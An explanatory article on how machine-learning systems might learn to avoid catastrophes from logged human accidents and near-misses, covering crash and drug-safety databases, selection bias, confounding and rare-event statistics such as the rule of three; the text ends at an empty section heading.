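# Learning to avoid catastrophes from logged human accidents and near-misses

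## What accident logs record and what offline learning does with them

An accident log records things that went wrong, such as road crashes, bad reactions to drugs, and aircraft that flew too low. Police officers, doctors, pilots and researchers have kept such logs for decades, mostly so that other people could learn from them. Offline learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act only from a log that others collected. It does not act in the world while it trains, so it cannot add to the log. The question is whether a machine such as a driving system or a treatment recommender can learn from people's past accidents to avoid causing its own.

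The standard way to train a program to act is to let it act, score the results, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. A driving system trained this way would have to crash to learn about collisions. That is acceptable in a video game, but on a public road each crash could kill someone. The system therefore has to learn about collisions from another source, such as records of the many collisions human drivers have already had.

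### States, actions and outcomes

In offline learning, a *state* is the situation at one moment, limited to what matters for choosing an action. An *action* is what the driver, doctor or machine does in that state. The *outcome* is what follows, and the *reward* is a number that scores how good or bad it is. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state.

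In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) defined the state, action and reward for driving, using recordings of real traffic published by the self-driving car company Waymo. The state includes the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, the positions and movements of the 15 nearest road users, the nearby lanes and crosswalks, the route ahead and the traffic light. The action is an acceleration and a steering angle, and the recordings supply one such pair every tenth of a second. The reward rises with progress along the route and falls with uncomfortable manoeuvres. It also falls at an increasing rate as the time left before hitting the vehicle in front drops further below a threshold.

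The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write that total as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, H is the last step, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

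If a fatal crash is just a large negative number in a sum like this, enough punctual arrivals can outweigh it. A *catastrophe* is an outcome, such as a death on the road, so harmful or irreversible that later good results cannot make up for it.

### Trial and error, imitation and offline learning

Trial and error depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions to see what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and that neither is designed to avoid dangerous ones. A robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground. Its designers can add a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too low, but such rules work only where few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The paper gives the example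 of a person who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. An accident log is like the book, because a system can learn from it about dangerous actions without taking them.

The simplest way to use a log is imitation. Its basic form, behavioural cloning, trains a program to predict what the person did in each recorded state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends it as the first baseline in any offline study. Cloning ignores outcomes, which does little harm when the log shows competent people at work. It is a serious defect when the log shows accidents, because the program learns to copy the actions that led to them.

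A clone's small errors also build up. Suppose it chooses wrongly with probability ε in states like those in the log. One wrong choice can take it into a state the log does not contain, where it may keep choosing wrongly until the end. Levine and colleagues repeat a known result: over H steps, the best available guaranteed upper limit on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the program could instead drive for itself and ask an expert for the right action in every state it reached, the limit would grow only with Hε. Nine seconds of driving at ten decisions a second makes H equal to 90. With ε at 1 in 1,000, H²ε is 8.1 and Hε is 0.09. These limits describe the worst case, and a given clone may do better.

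Offline learning uses the same fixed log as imitation but, like trial and error, aims for a high total reward. Each entry holds a state, the action somebody took, the reward, and the next state. The program uses the rewards to estimate which actions lead to high totals, and it acts in the world only after training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the field as learning from historical data without further interaction, and gives clinical trials and autonomous systems as examples where new data are expensive, slow or risky to collect. In medicine, Levine and colleagues think offline learning might be the only workable way to learn a treatment policy, since no clinician would let a partly trained policy treat patients.

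Because it uses outcomes, an offline learner can in principle do better than the people in its log. It can favour the better of the actions they took, or join the good part of one record to the good part of another. But doing better means doing something different, and the log shows only what followed from what people did. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. They also put exploration outside the scope of the method, so if the log contains no example of some good course of action, the program has no way to look for one.

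Guillen-Perez compared imitation with offline learning, using the same Waymo recordings and the same kind of neural network for both. The offline method gives lower scores to actions absent from the log. In 1,000 simulated scenarios that neither program had seen, the offline learner succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best imitator and had a collision rate 7.4 times lower. This is good evidence for scoring outcomes over copying actions, at least in this simulator. It is much weaker evidence about learning from accidents, because the recordings show expert driving and the penalty for closing in on the car ahead came from a formula that Guillen-Perez wrote into the reward.

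### What a learner needs from a record

Ideally, a learner would have the situation, action and outcome for every occasion, including those when nothing happened. People who study accidents tend to forget them. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, use mirror checks to explain why uneventful cases are needed. Drivers check their mirrors all the time, so they will often have done so shortly before a crash. Somebody who looked only at crashes could conclude that checking mirrors is dangerous. That person lacks the *exposure*, which is how often drivers check their mirrors whether or not a crash follows. Exposure is the denominator of a risk, and most accident logs do not record it.

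### Counts and coded fields

The largest logs reduce each accident to a row of codes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, keeps the main logs of road crashes in the United States. Its *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, which has operated since 1975, is a census of crashes on public roads that kill somebody within 30 days. State employees fill in more than 170 data elements per crash from documents such as police reports, driver records, death certificates and toxicology results. Software then checks the codes against each other. In NHTSA's own example, it rejects a crash coded as happening both at 11 a.m. and at dusk.

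For less deadly crashes, NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System* draws a sample from the 6 to 7 million crashes that police report each year. The reports come from 60 areas chosen to reflect the country. Coders record about 120 data elements for each selected report, using only information in the report itself. The sample excludes crashes that were not reported to the police.

These files are useful for counting crashes, for example to show that deaths at night are rising or that some type of junction has a bad record. They are much less useful to a program that has to choose actions. They record the outcome in detail and the situation in outline, but mostly omit the action, since a coded row does not trace how the driver braked and steered from one second to the next. They also contain only crashes. Every row in the fatality census involves a death, so the file alone cannot show how often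 drivers did the same thing on the same sort of road and arrived safely.

Drug-safety reports are similar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects and medication errors from companies, health workers and patients, and codes the events with a standard medical dictionary. On March 11, 2026, it moved these reports from an older database to a new one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The action is at least explicit in these reports, because each one names a drug. But the FDA warns that nobody has verified the reports, that some are duplicates or incomplete, and that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event. People who took the drug and felt fine have no reason to report it, so the reports cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs, as the FDA also warns.

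### Written narratives

Many of the codes are based on a written account. Police write a crash report after the event, drawing on a visit to the scene, a reconstruction and interviews with the people involved. Aviation has gone further and built a system around participants' own accounts. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces that system to December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain before landing. Their company told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

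The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send in reports, and an analyst removes any details that could identify them. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month.

A narrative can record what coded fields leave out, especially the reasons for an action. A flight recorder could show that a crew descended to 1,800 feet, but a narrative can add that they believed their clearance allowed it, which is the part another pilot can use. Narratives are hard for a learning program to use because a person or another program must first convert the prose into states and actions. Writers also leave out what they did not notice or thought too obvious to mention, and the reports do not count the crews who flew the same approach and read the clearance correctly.

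### Full sequences

The records best suited to offline learning come from devices that record continuously. Between 2010 and 2013, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) put cameras, radar and motion sensors in the cars of about 3,400 American volunteers, who then drove as usual. The recordings include the driver's face and hands, the road in front and behind, and the car's speed and pedal use. Hankey and colleagues used software to search 5.5 million trip files for warning signs such as braking at 0.65 g or harder, and staff then checked the candidates on video. They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, in which someone had to swerve, brake or accelerate sharply to avoid a crash. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives higher totals of more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes, in a database covering over 32 million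 miles.

The team also randomly sampled 20,000 stretches of uneventful driving, in proportion to how long each person had driven, with at least one from every driver in the study. These stretches provide the exposure data that a crash census lacks.

SHRP 2 contains few serious crashes. It counts any contact that transfers measurable energy as a crash, even a tyre clipping a kerb on a tight turn. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the big crash databases cover many crashes in little detail, while sensor recordings are detailed but include few serious collisions. Researchers therefore know how people drive but have little second-by-second evidence of how they crash.

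Intensive care produces sequences of the same kind, and bad outcomes are common there. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) released the records of 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. Each stay is a series of measurements (the state) and of drugs, fluids and procedures (the actions). Dates of death, up to one year after the last discharge, give the outcome. The database includes both patients who recovered and patients who died.

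Even so, it records routine work, not an experiment. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the data uncleaned and warn of implausible values. The entry for a procedure identifies the person who typed it in, who may not be the person who performed it. The tables also omit anything a doctor saw at the bedside and acted on but never charted, even though it may be the reason for a recorded treatment.

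### A junction with a million approaches

An invented example helps show what a program can and cannot learn from a log, even one more complete than any of these. Suppose drivers approach a certain junction 1,000,000 times, and the log records what the driver did each time and whether a crash followed. Nearly all the drivers brake early, some keep their speed, a handful swerve onto the shoulder, and none reverse.

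| What the driver does | Times in the log | True risk of a crash each time | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Keeps speed | 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Swerves onto the shoulder | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.5 |
| Reverses | 0 | not specified | none |

The expected number of crashes is the number of approaches multiplied by the true risk of a crash per approach. The learner has access to the approaches, actions and crashes in the log, but not to the true risks.

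## Selection bias in what gets recorded

The log in that example includes every approach to the junction, but a real police file would hold only the crashes, about 20 of them. Roughly 10 would involve drivers who braked early and 10 would involve drivers who kept their speed, so a program that learned from the file would rate the two actions as equally dangerous, when keeping speed is actually 100 times as dangerous. The program would be wrong even if every entry were accurate, because the file leaves out the approaches that didn't end in a crash. This error is called *selection bias*, and it arises when what happens in an event affects whether anybody records it.

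### Crash files and the missing denominator

A crash file shows how often each action came before a crash, written P(a | crash). To choose an action, a program needs the reverse, P(crash | a), which is the chance that the action ends in a crash. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{crash}) \; P(\text{crash})}{P(a)}$$

At the junction, P(a | crash) is 0.49 for both braking early and keeping speed, and P(crash) is about 20 in a million in both calculations. The two actions differ only in exposure, P(a), which is 0.99 for braking early and 0.0099 for keeping speed. Multiplying P(a | crash) by P(crash) and dividing by P(a) gives the true risks, which are 1 in 100,000 for braking early and 1 in 1,000 for keeping speed. A crash file does not contain P(a), and collecting more crashes does not help. After a hundred years the file would show the same equal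 split with less random error, so the program would be more confident in the wrong conclusion that the two actions are equally risky.

The missing piece is smaller than it looks, though. P(crash) cancels out of any comparison between two actions a and b:

$$\frac{P(\text{crash} \mid a)}{P(\text{crash} \mid b)} = \frac{P(a \mid \text{crash})}{P(b \mid \text{crash})} \times \frac{P(b)}{P(a)}$$

To rank the two actions, the program needs only the ratio of their frequencies, which a modest sample of ordinary approaches could provide.

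The same omission weakened the case against launching the space shuttle Challenger. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA about the next morning's launch. The forecast was for freezing weather, and the engineers recommended waiting because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. The discussion of past flights centred on those where hot gas had damaged the O-rings. That had happened at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, but also at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

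The presidential commission that investigated the accident put the undamaged flights back in, in its 1986 report. It counted 24 earlier flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or warmer | 3 | 17 |

All four cold launches had damage, compared with three of the 20 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The damaged flights alone don't show this pattern, because four were cold and three were warm.

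Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to 23 of these flights, leaving out one whose boosters had sunk at sea. For a launch at 31°F, they estimated at least a 13% chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. Waiting for 60°F would have cut that to about 2%. The 13% estimate is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so they had to extrapolate well beyond the data. They also did the work after the accident, when everybody knew which variable to look at. But anyone could have drawn up the table the night before the launch, without a model.

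### What people report

Exposure data do not help if people report crashes more readily after some actions than after others. Let q(a) be the chance that a crash following action a reaches the log. The crash rate that a program can calculate is then

$$\text{recorded rate}(a) = P(\text{crash} \mid a) \times q(a)$$

Suppose half the drivers who keep their speed and crash drive away without calling the police, because they expect to be blamed, while everyone who brakes early and crashes reports it. The file now holds about 5 crashes for keeping speed and 10 for braking early, so keeping speed looks safer. Adjusting for exposure, meaning how often drivers take each action, corrects the ranking here, but keeping speed looks only 50 times as dangerous instead of 100. The ranking is correct only because the true gap is so large. If keeping speed were 1.5 times as dangerous as braking early, the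 same under-reporting would make it look 25% safer, even after adjusting for exposure.

Severity also affects which crashes get recorded. A driver who brakes hard just before a collision may turn a serious crash into a dented bumper, which nobody reports. Braking then appears in police data to prevent crashes when it has only made them milder.

Official records include nearly all fatal crashes but miss many minor ones. Li and colleagues repeat an estimate that police reports miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) cites another source's claim that more than two-thirds of minor and property-damage crashes go unreported. To correct for unreported crashes, an analyst would multiply the recorded minor crashes by about 1.5 using the first estimate, or by at least 3 using the second.

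To avoid relying on official reports, Zhai and colleagues collected 2,119 videos of cars with driver-assistance systems from YouTube and similar sites. This introduces a different selection bias, since people upload what they think others will watch. The collection has 1,040 collisions and only 602 near-misses, whereas near-crashes outnumbered crashes in the SHRP 2 study, where cameras ran all the time. The studies differ in their definitions and cars, but one would expect this reversal if people prefer to post crashes.

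Under-reporting is even greater for drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with an independent count of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. The share that goes unreported probably differs between drugs, because a doctor who has just read a warning about a drug is more likely to suspect it and report a reaction. Comparing drugs by their number of reports could therefore mislead.

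The best recent evidence on hospitals comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Nobody can count missing reports from the reports that were filed, so for HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), reviewers read patients' medical records. They covered 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The reviewers found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, whether or not the hospital had noticed.

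For its July 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG asked hospitals whether their own incident-reporting or surveillance systems contained these events, and got answers about 266 of them. Hospitals had captured 94, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that they had missed 49% and that the office could not tell what had happened with the other 16%. Hospitals did worse in the office's 2012 study, missing 86%. The new figures cover a single month, and hospitals answered roughly five years later, so a few answers may be wrong.

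The reasons events went unrecorded are more useful to a learner than the total number missed. In 46% of the missed events, staff did not regard the event as harm, often seeing it as a known complication or side effect. TechTarget reports that in another 20%, staff could not separate the event from the patient's underlying disease. The log therefore tends to omit a treatment's expected harms, which a program would need to choose between treatments. Fierce Healthcare adds that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, and missed harm from surgery more often than other harm. A program comparing surgery with drugs would therefore rate surgery too favourably.

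More records drop out before they reach any shared database. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and hospitals reported 5. The 10 unreported events included two that contributed to deaths. Some staff had misread the rules. In one case, they classed an infection as present on admission when it had developed more than three days later. Hospitals also reported 7 other events voluntarily, so 12 of the 266 events, or fewer than 1 in 20, reached an outside body. This count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential.

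Even plainly visible injuries can go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a summary of the office's work, lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries.

### The federal order on automated vehicles

Legal thresholds also decide what enters a log, and they are easier to study because somebody has written them down. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets the current rules. The system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. What companies must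 report then depends on the damage and on the technology:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | Monthly | No report |
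| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| Near-miss without any impact | No report | No report |

These rules alone can make automated systems look worse. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) estimates that the agency will receive 5,425 initial reports a year about automated driving systems and 3,704 about Level 2 systems. But nearly half of the reports about automated systems (2,615) would concern minor crashes that nobody has to report for Level 2. Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers must account for the same mismatch in reporting thresholds.

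Which crashes get recorded also depends on the vehicle's equipment. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers learn of a crash almost at once because the car transmits data. Others hear about it only if the owner complains, and may never find out that the driver-assistance system was on. A manufacturer with better monitoring can therefore have more reported crashes than a rival with equally safe cars. Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

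The 2025 amendment to the order added the $1,000 threshold, so a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rule rather than from better driving.

Several people who commented on the order in spring 2026 asked for more data, but NHTSA left the order unchanged. It declined to require mileage, more detailed data about conditions such as traffic signals, or reports of near-misses, mainly because of the burden on companies. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare technologies. Limited reporting is reasonable for that purpose, since one crash can be enough to reveal a faulty sensor and the agency can demand more data when it investigates. But a learning program needs the information that NHTSA left out. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

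### Confounding by severity

Complete records with full exposure can still mislead because of *confounding*, which occurs when some factor influences both the action people choose and the outcome. In medicine that factor is usually how ill the patient is, since doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients.

Suppose a drug halves every patient's risk of death. Of 2,000 patients, half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

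| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 180 of 900 died (20%) | 2 of 100 died (2%) | 182 of 1,000 died (18.2%) |
| No drug | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 36 of 900 died (4%) | 76 of 1,000 died (7.6%) |

The drug halves deaths in each group. In the last column it appears to more than double them, because most of the people who got it were already in danger. A program that ignored severity would learn to withhold a drug that saves lives.

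With s for severity, the rate in the last column is

$$P(\text{death} \mid a) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid a, s)\, P(s \mid a)$$

What the program needs is the death rate if everybody received treatment a, which replaces P(s | a) with the severity of the whole population:

$$P(\text{death if all receive } a) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid a, s)\, P(s)$$

That gives 11% with the drug and 22% without it. The correction assumes that the log records severity and everything else that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Hospital databases don't record all of this, because doctors notice things they never chart. This is a particular worry in records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

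In a real case, a similar error in the opposite direction made high-risk patients look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average.

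The rule correctly predicted what would happen under existing care, but using it to guide treatment could have killed people, because a hospital that followed it would have sent asthma patients home and removed the care that had kept their death rate low. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because nobody could inspect it for the same mistake or others like it. They noticed the asthma problem only because one model was readable and doctors already knew the rule was unsafe to follow, so these checks would miss a confounder that doctors do not know about.

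### Records that companies keep to themselves

Some of the most useful records never leave the organisation that made them. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why companies developing self-driving cars rarely share data on crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with such data, three of whom had academic affiliations.

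The interviewees did not think privacy was the main obstacle. Most already blurred faces in their recordings, and they thought the technical problems of handling large files were solvable. They also agreed that sharing would be useful. One said it was wasteful for many companies' cars to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area recording the same streets.

Their main objection was that crash data would reveal how a company works. One interviewee said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." Which events a company labels as dangerous shows how it defines safety, and the format and labels reveal the design of its sensors and software, including unreleased prototypes. The data also show where its system fails and may bear on who is legally responsible for a crash. Preparing such data is expensive too, and another interviewee's company had a team of 600 to 700 people labelling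 recordings.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, because companies guard this information closely, and they acknowledge that people willing to talk may be more open than their colleagues. If so, the industry is probably more secretive than the interviews suggest. NHTSA's order also lets companies ask the agency to keep confidential three items that would be useful to a program learning from the crash: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

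Public driving data has the opposite bias to police files. Sandhaus and colleagues cite reviews that found that the datasets companies do release consist mostly of everyday driving. These datasets cover a lot of driving but almost no crashes, so a program can learn from them what drivers normally do but very little about what goes wrong. Each company learns mainly from its own failures, as airlines did before NASA set up its shared reporting system.

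The interviewees were more hopeful about arrangements that let each company keep its own data. In federated learning, for example, companies pass around a shared model and each one trains it on its own records. This would spread some of the lessons without handing over the recordings, but it wouldn't help with crashes that a company failed to record.

### Corrections and what they assume

*Matched controls* supply missing exposure. The analyst pairs each crash with one or more uneventful occasions that resemble it, then compares how often the action occurred in each set. At the junction, a random sample of 1,000 uneventful approaches would include about 990 drivers who braked early and 10 who kept their speed. With the 20 crashes from the police file, this gives the odds ratio

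$$\frac{\text{crashes keeping speed} \,/\, \text{crashes braking early}}{\text{controls keeping speed} \,/\, \text{controls braking early}} = \frac{9.9 / 9.9}{10 / 990} = 99$$

When crashes are rare, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of the risks, which is 100 here. The estimate would be rough because only 10 controls kept their speed, but it needs only a thousandth of the data in the full log. SHRP 2 uses 20,000 randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving as controls.

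The method assumes that the controls come from the same population as the crashes, and that the action did not affect which controls the analyst picked. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, show how much the choice of controls can change an estimate. They studied 699 drivers who owned mobile phones and had crashed, and compared each driver's phone records for the ten minutes before the crash with the same ten minutes on the previous day. They found that 157 people had phoned only before the crash and 24 only on the day before, a ratio of 6.5. But some of the drivers had not been driving the day before, so they were not at risk of crashing then. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to 4.3. Comparing each driver with himself or herself removes differences in age, skill and temperament, but not passing conditions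 such as being late for work, which might make someone both phone and speed.

*Weighting* deals with under-reporting. If the chance that a crash like crash i gets reported is q_i, the analyst counts each reported crash as 1/q_i crashes:

$$\text{estimated crashes} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reported}} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

If drivers report half of the crashes that follow keeping speed, each reported crash counts double, and the 5 in the file become 10 again. Estimating the reporting rate q_i is difficult because it requires an independent check, such as HHS OIG's review of medical records. By its figures, hospitals captured between 35% and 51% of harm events, depending on what happened in the unclear cases, so each captured event represents between 2 and 2.8 real ones. A single weight for all events would still be wrong, because hospitals miss more of the harm from surgery. Each type of event with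 a different reporting rate needs its own weight, but dividing 94 captured events by type soon leaves too few of each to estimate one.

Weighting also works only if every type of event has some chance of being recorded. Under the federal order, companies do not have to report a crash in which another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage. If no company reports such crashes, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

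*Capture–recapture* estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists, and takes its name from a way of counting wild animals. If one list has n₁ cases, the other has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

Suppose police have 500 crashes on file, hospitals have 450, and 330 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 500 × 450 / 330, or about 680. It assumes that being on one list does not make a crash more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because a serious crash tends to bring both the police and an ambulance. The same counts could come from 1,000 crashes, 500 serious and 500 minor, if police and hospitals each recorded 80% of the serious ones, police recorded 20% of the minor ones and hospitals 10%, all independently. The estimate would then be almost a third too low. Applying the formula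 to serious and minor crashes separately correctly gives 500 for each, but the analyst has to know that severity links the lists.

The method also depends on recognising the same crash in both lists, which privacy rules can prevent. The public files from NHTSA's order give the month of a crash but not the day, and they omit the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Even when the matching works, the method gives only the number of missing crashes. A program can learn that several hundred minor crashes are missing, but not how the drivers in them braked or steered.

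## Rare catastrophes and what an empty record means

Even if a log records every approach to the junction and every crash, and no hidden factor confounds the comparison, a program that learns from it can still go wrong simply because crashes are rare.

Keeping speed leads to a crash in only one in 1,000 approaches, but the log has about 10 of these crashes. Swerving onto the shoulder can also lead to a crash, but the log has only 100 swerves and may contain no such crash. Other harms may be missing because nobody has thought of them. For example, a swerving car might scatter gravel that brings down a motorcyclist an hour later. A log that records only whether the swerving car crashed would count that swerve as harmless, however often this happened. More data helps with crashes that are merely rare, and statistics can put an upper bound on the probability of an event that has not happened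 yet. Neither helps with a harm that nobody has imagined until somebody thinks to record it.

### The rule of three

Suppose an action causes a crash with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of n tries without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the risk at which a clean record becomes unlikely, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

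The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If nothing has happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. With any higher risk, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The true risk may be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not a best guess.

If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, for example, the drug could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000. All 24 space shuttle flights before Challenger's last one returned safely. For that record, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, on the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight, and the exact bound for so few flights is 11.7%. The record was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle on more than one in nine flights.

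At the junction, the true risk of a crash from swerving is 1 in 200. The chance that 100 swerves produce no crash is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

The most dangerous action that anybody tried therefore probably has a clean record. A typical log would look like this:

| What the driver does | Crashes in the log | Crash rate in the log | 95% upper bound | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
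| Brakes early | 10 in 990,000 | 0.001% | 0.0017% | 0.001% |
| Keeps speed | 10 in 9,900 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| Swerves onto the shoulder | 0 in 100 | 0% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Reverses | 0 in 0 | none | 100% | not specified |

A program that chose the action with the lowest crash rate in the log would swerve every time. If one of the 100 swerves had ended in a crash, the logged rate would be 1%, twice the true risk of 0.5%. A rate calculated from 100 swerves is always a whole percentage, so it can't match the true risk.

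The problem gets worse when a program has many actions to choose from. If drivers had tried 50 different manoeuvres 100 times each, all as dangerous as swerving, about 30 of them would have clean records. A program looking for the safest action would pick one of those 30, even though its record was clean only by chance.

Ranking actions by the upper bound puts them in the right order here. This is a simple form of *pessimism*, which in offline learning means scoring an action lower when the log has less data on it. But a completely harmless action that drivers had tried 100 times would also have a bound of 3%, and the program would avoid it just as strongly. Only more trials can tell the two apart. Lowering an action's bound to 1 in 100,000, the true risk of braking early, takes 300,000 tries without a crash. Swerving that many times would cause about 1,500 crashes.

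The bound covers crashes from causes that nobody imagined, as long as they are logged as crashes. But it assumes that future tries resemble past ones. If all 100 drivers swerved on dry days, the 3% bound does not apply to icy roads.

### Miles without a death

The same calculation works for miles driven. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026) estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads between January and June 2026, or 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 294 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than the country's drivers.

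Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, put the distance at 275 million miles, using the 2013 rate of 1.09. The distance has changed little, if at all, since then. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, but a half-year rate can understate the full year. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole year, which would make the distance 272 million miles.

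Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe this way before selling them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, though it did so while running a taxi service, not while testing before release. A fleet with the same death rate per mile as the average American driver would have about a 6% chance of driving that far without a death.

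Waymo's published comparison does not show whether its fleet did so, because the most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The figures imply about 3 crashes in that category, where human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer crashes that seriously injure someone. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer and could follow a different pattern. Analysts also caution that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record cannot support a bound for other kinds of road.

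Showing that a rate is below some limit is also much easier than measuring it. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require driving until about 96 people had died. At the 2013 rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their 100 cars. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Police reported 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet did better.

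These distances matter for learning as well as testing. At today's death rate, the 32 million miles of everyday driving in the SHRP 2 study would result in 0.3 deaths on average, and most likely none.

### The curse of rarity

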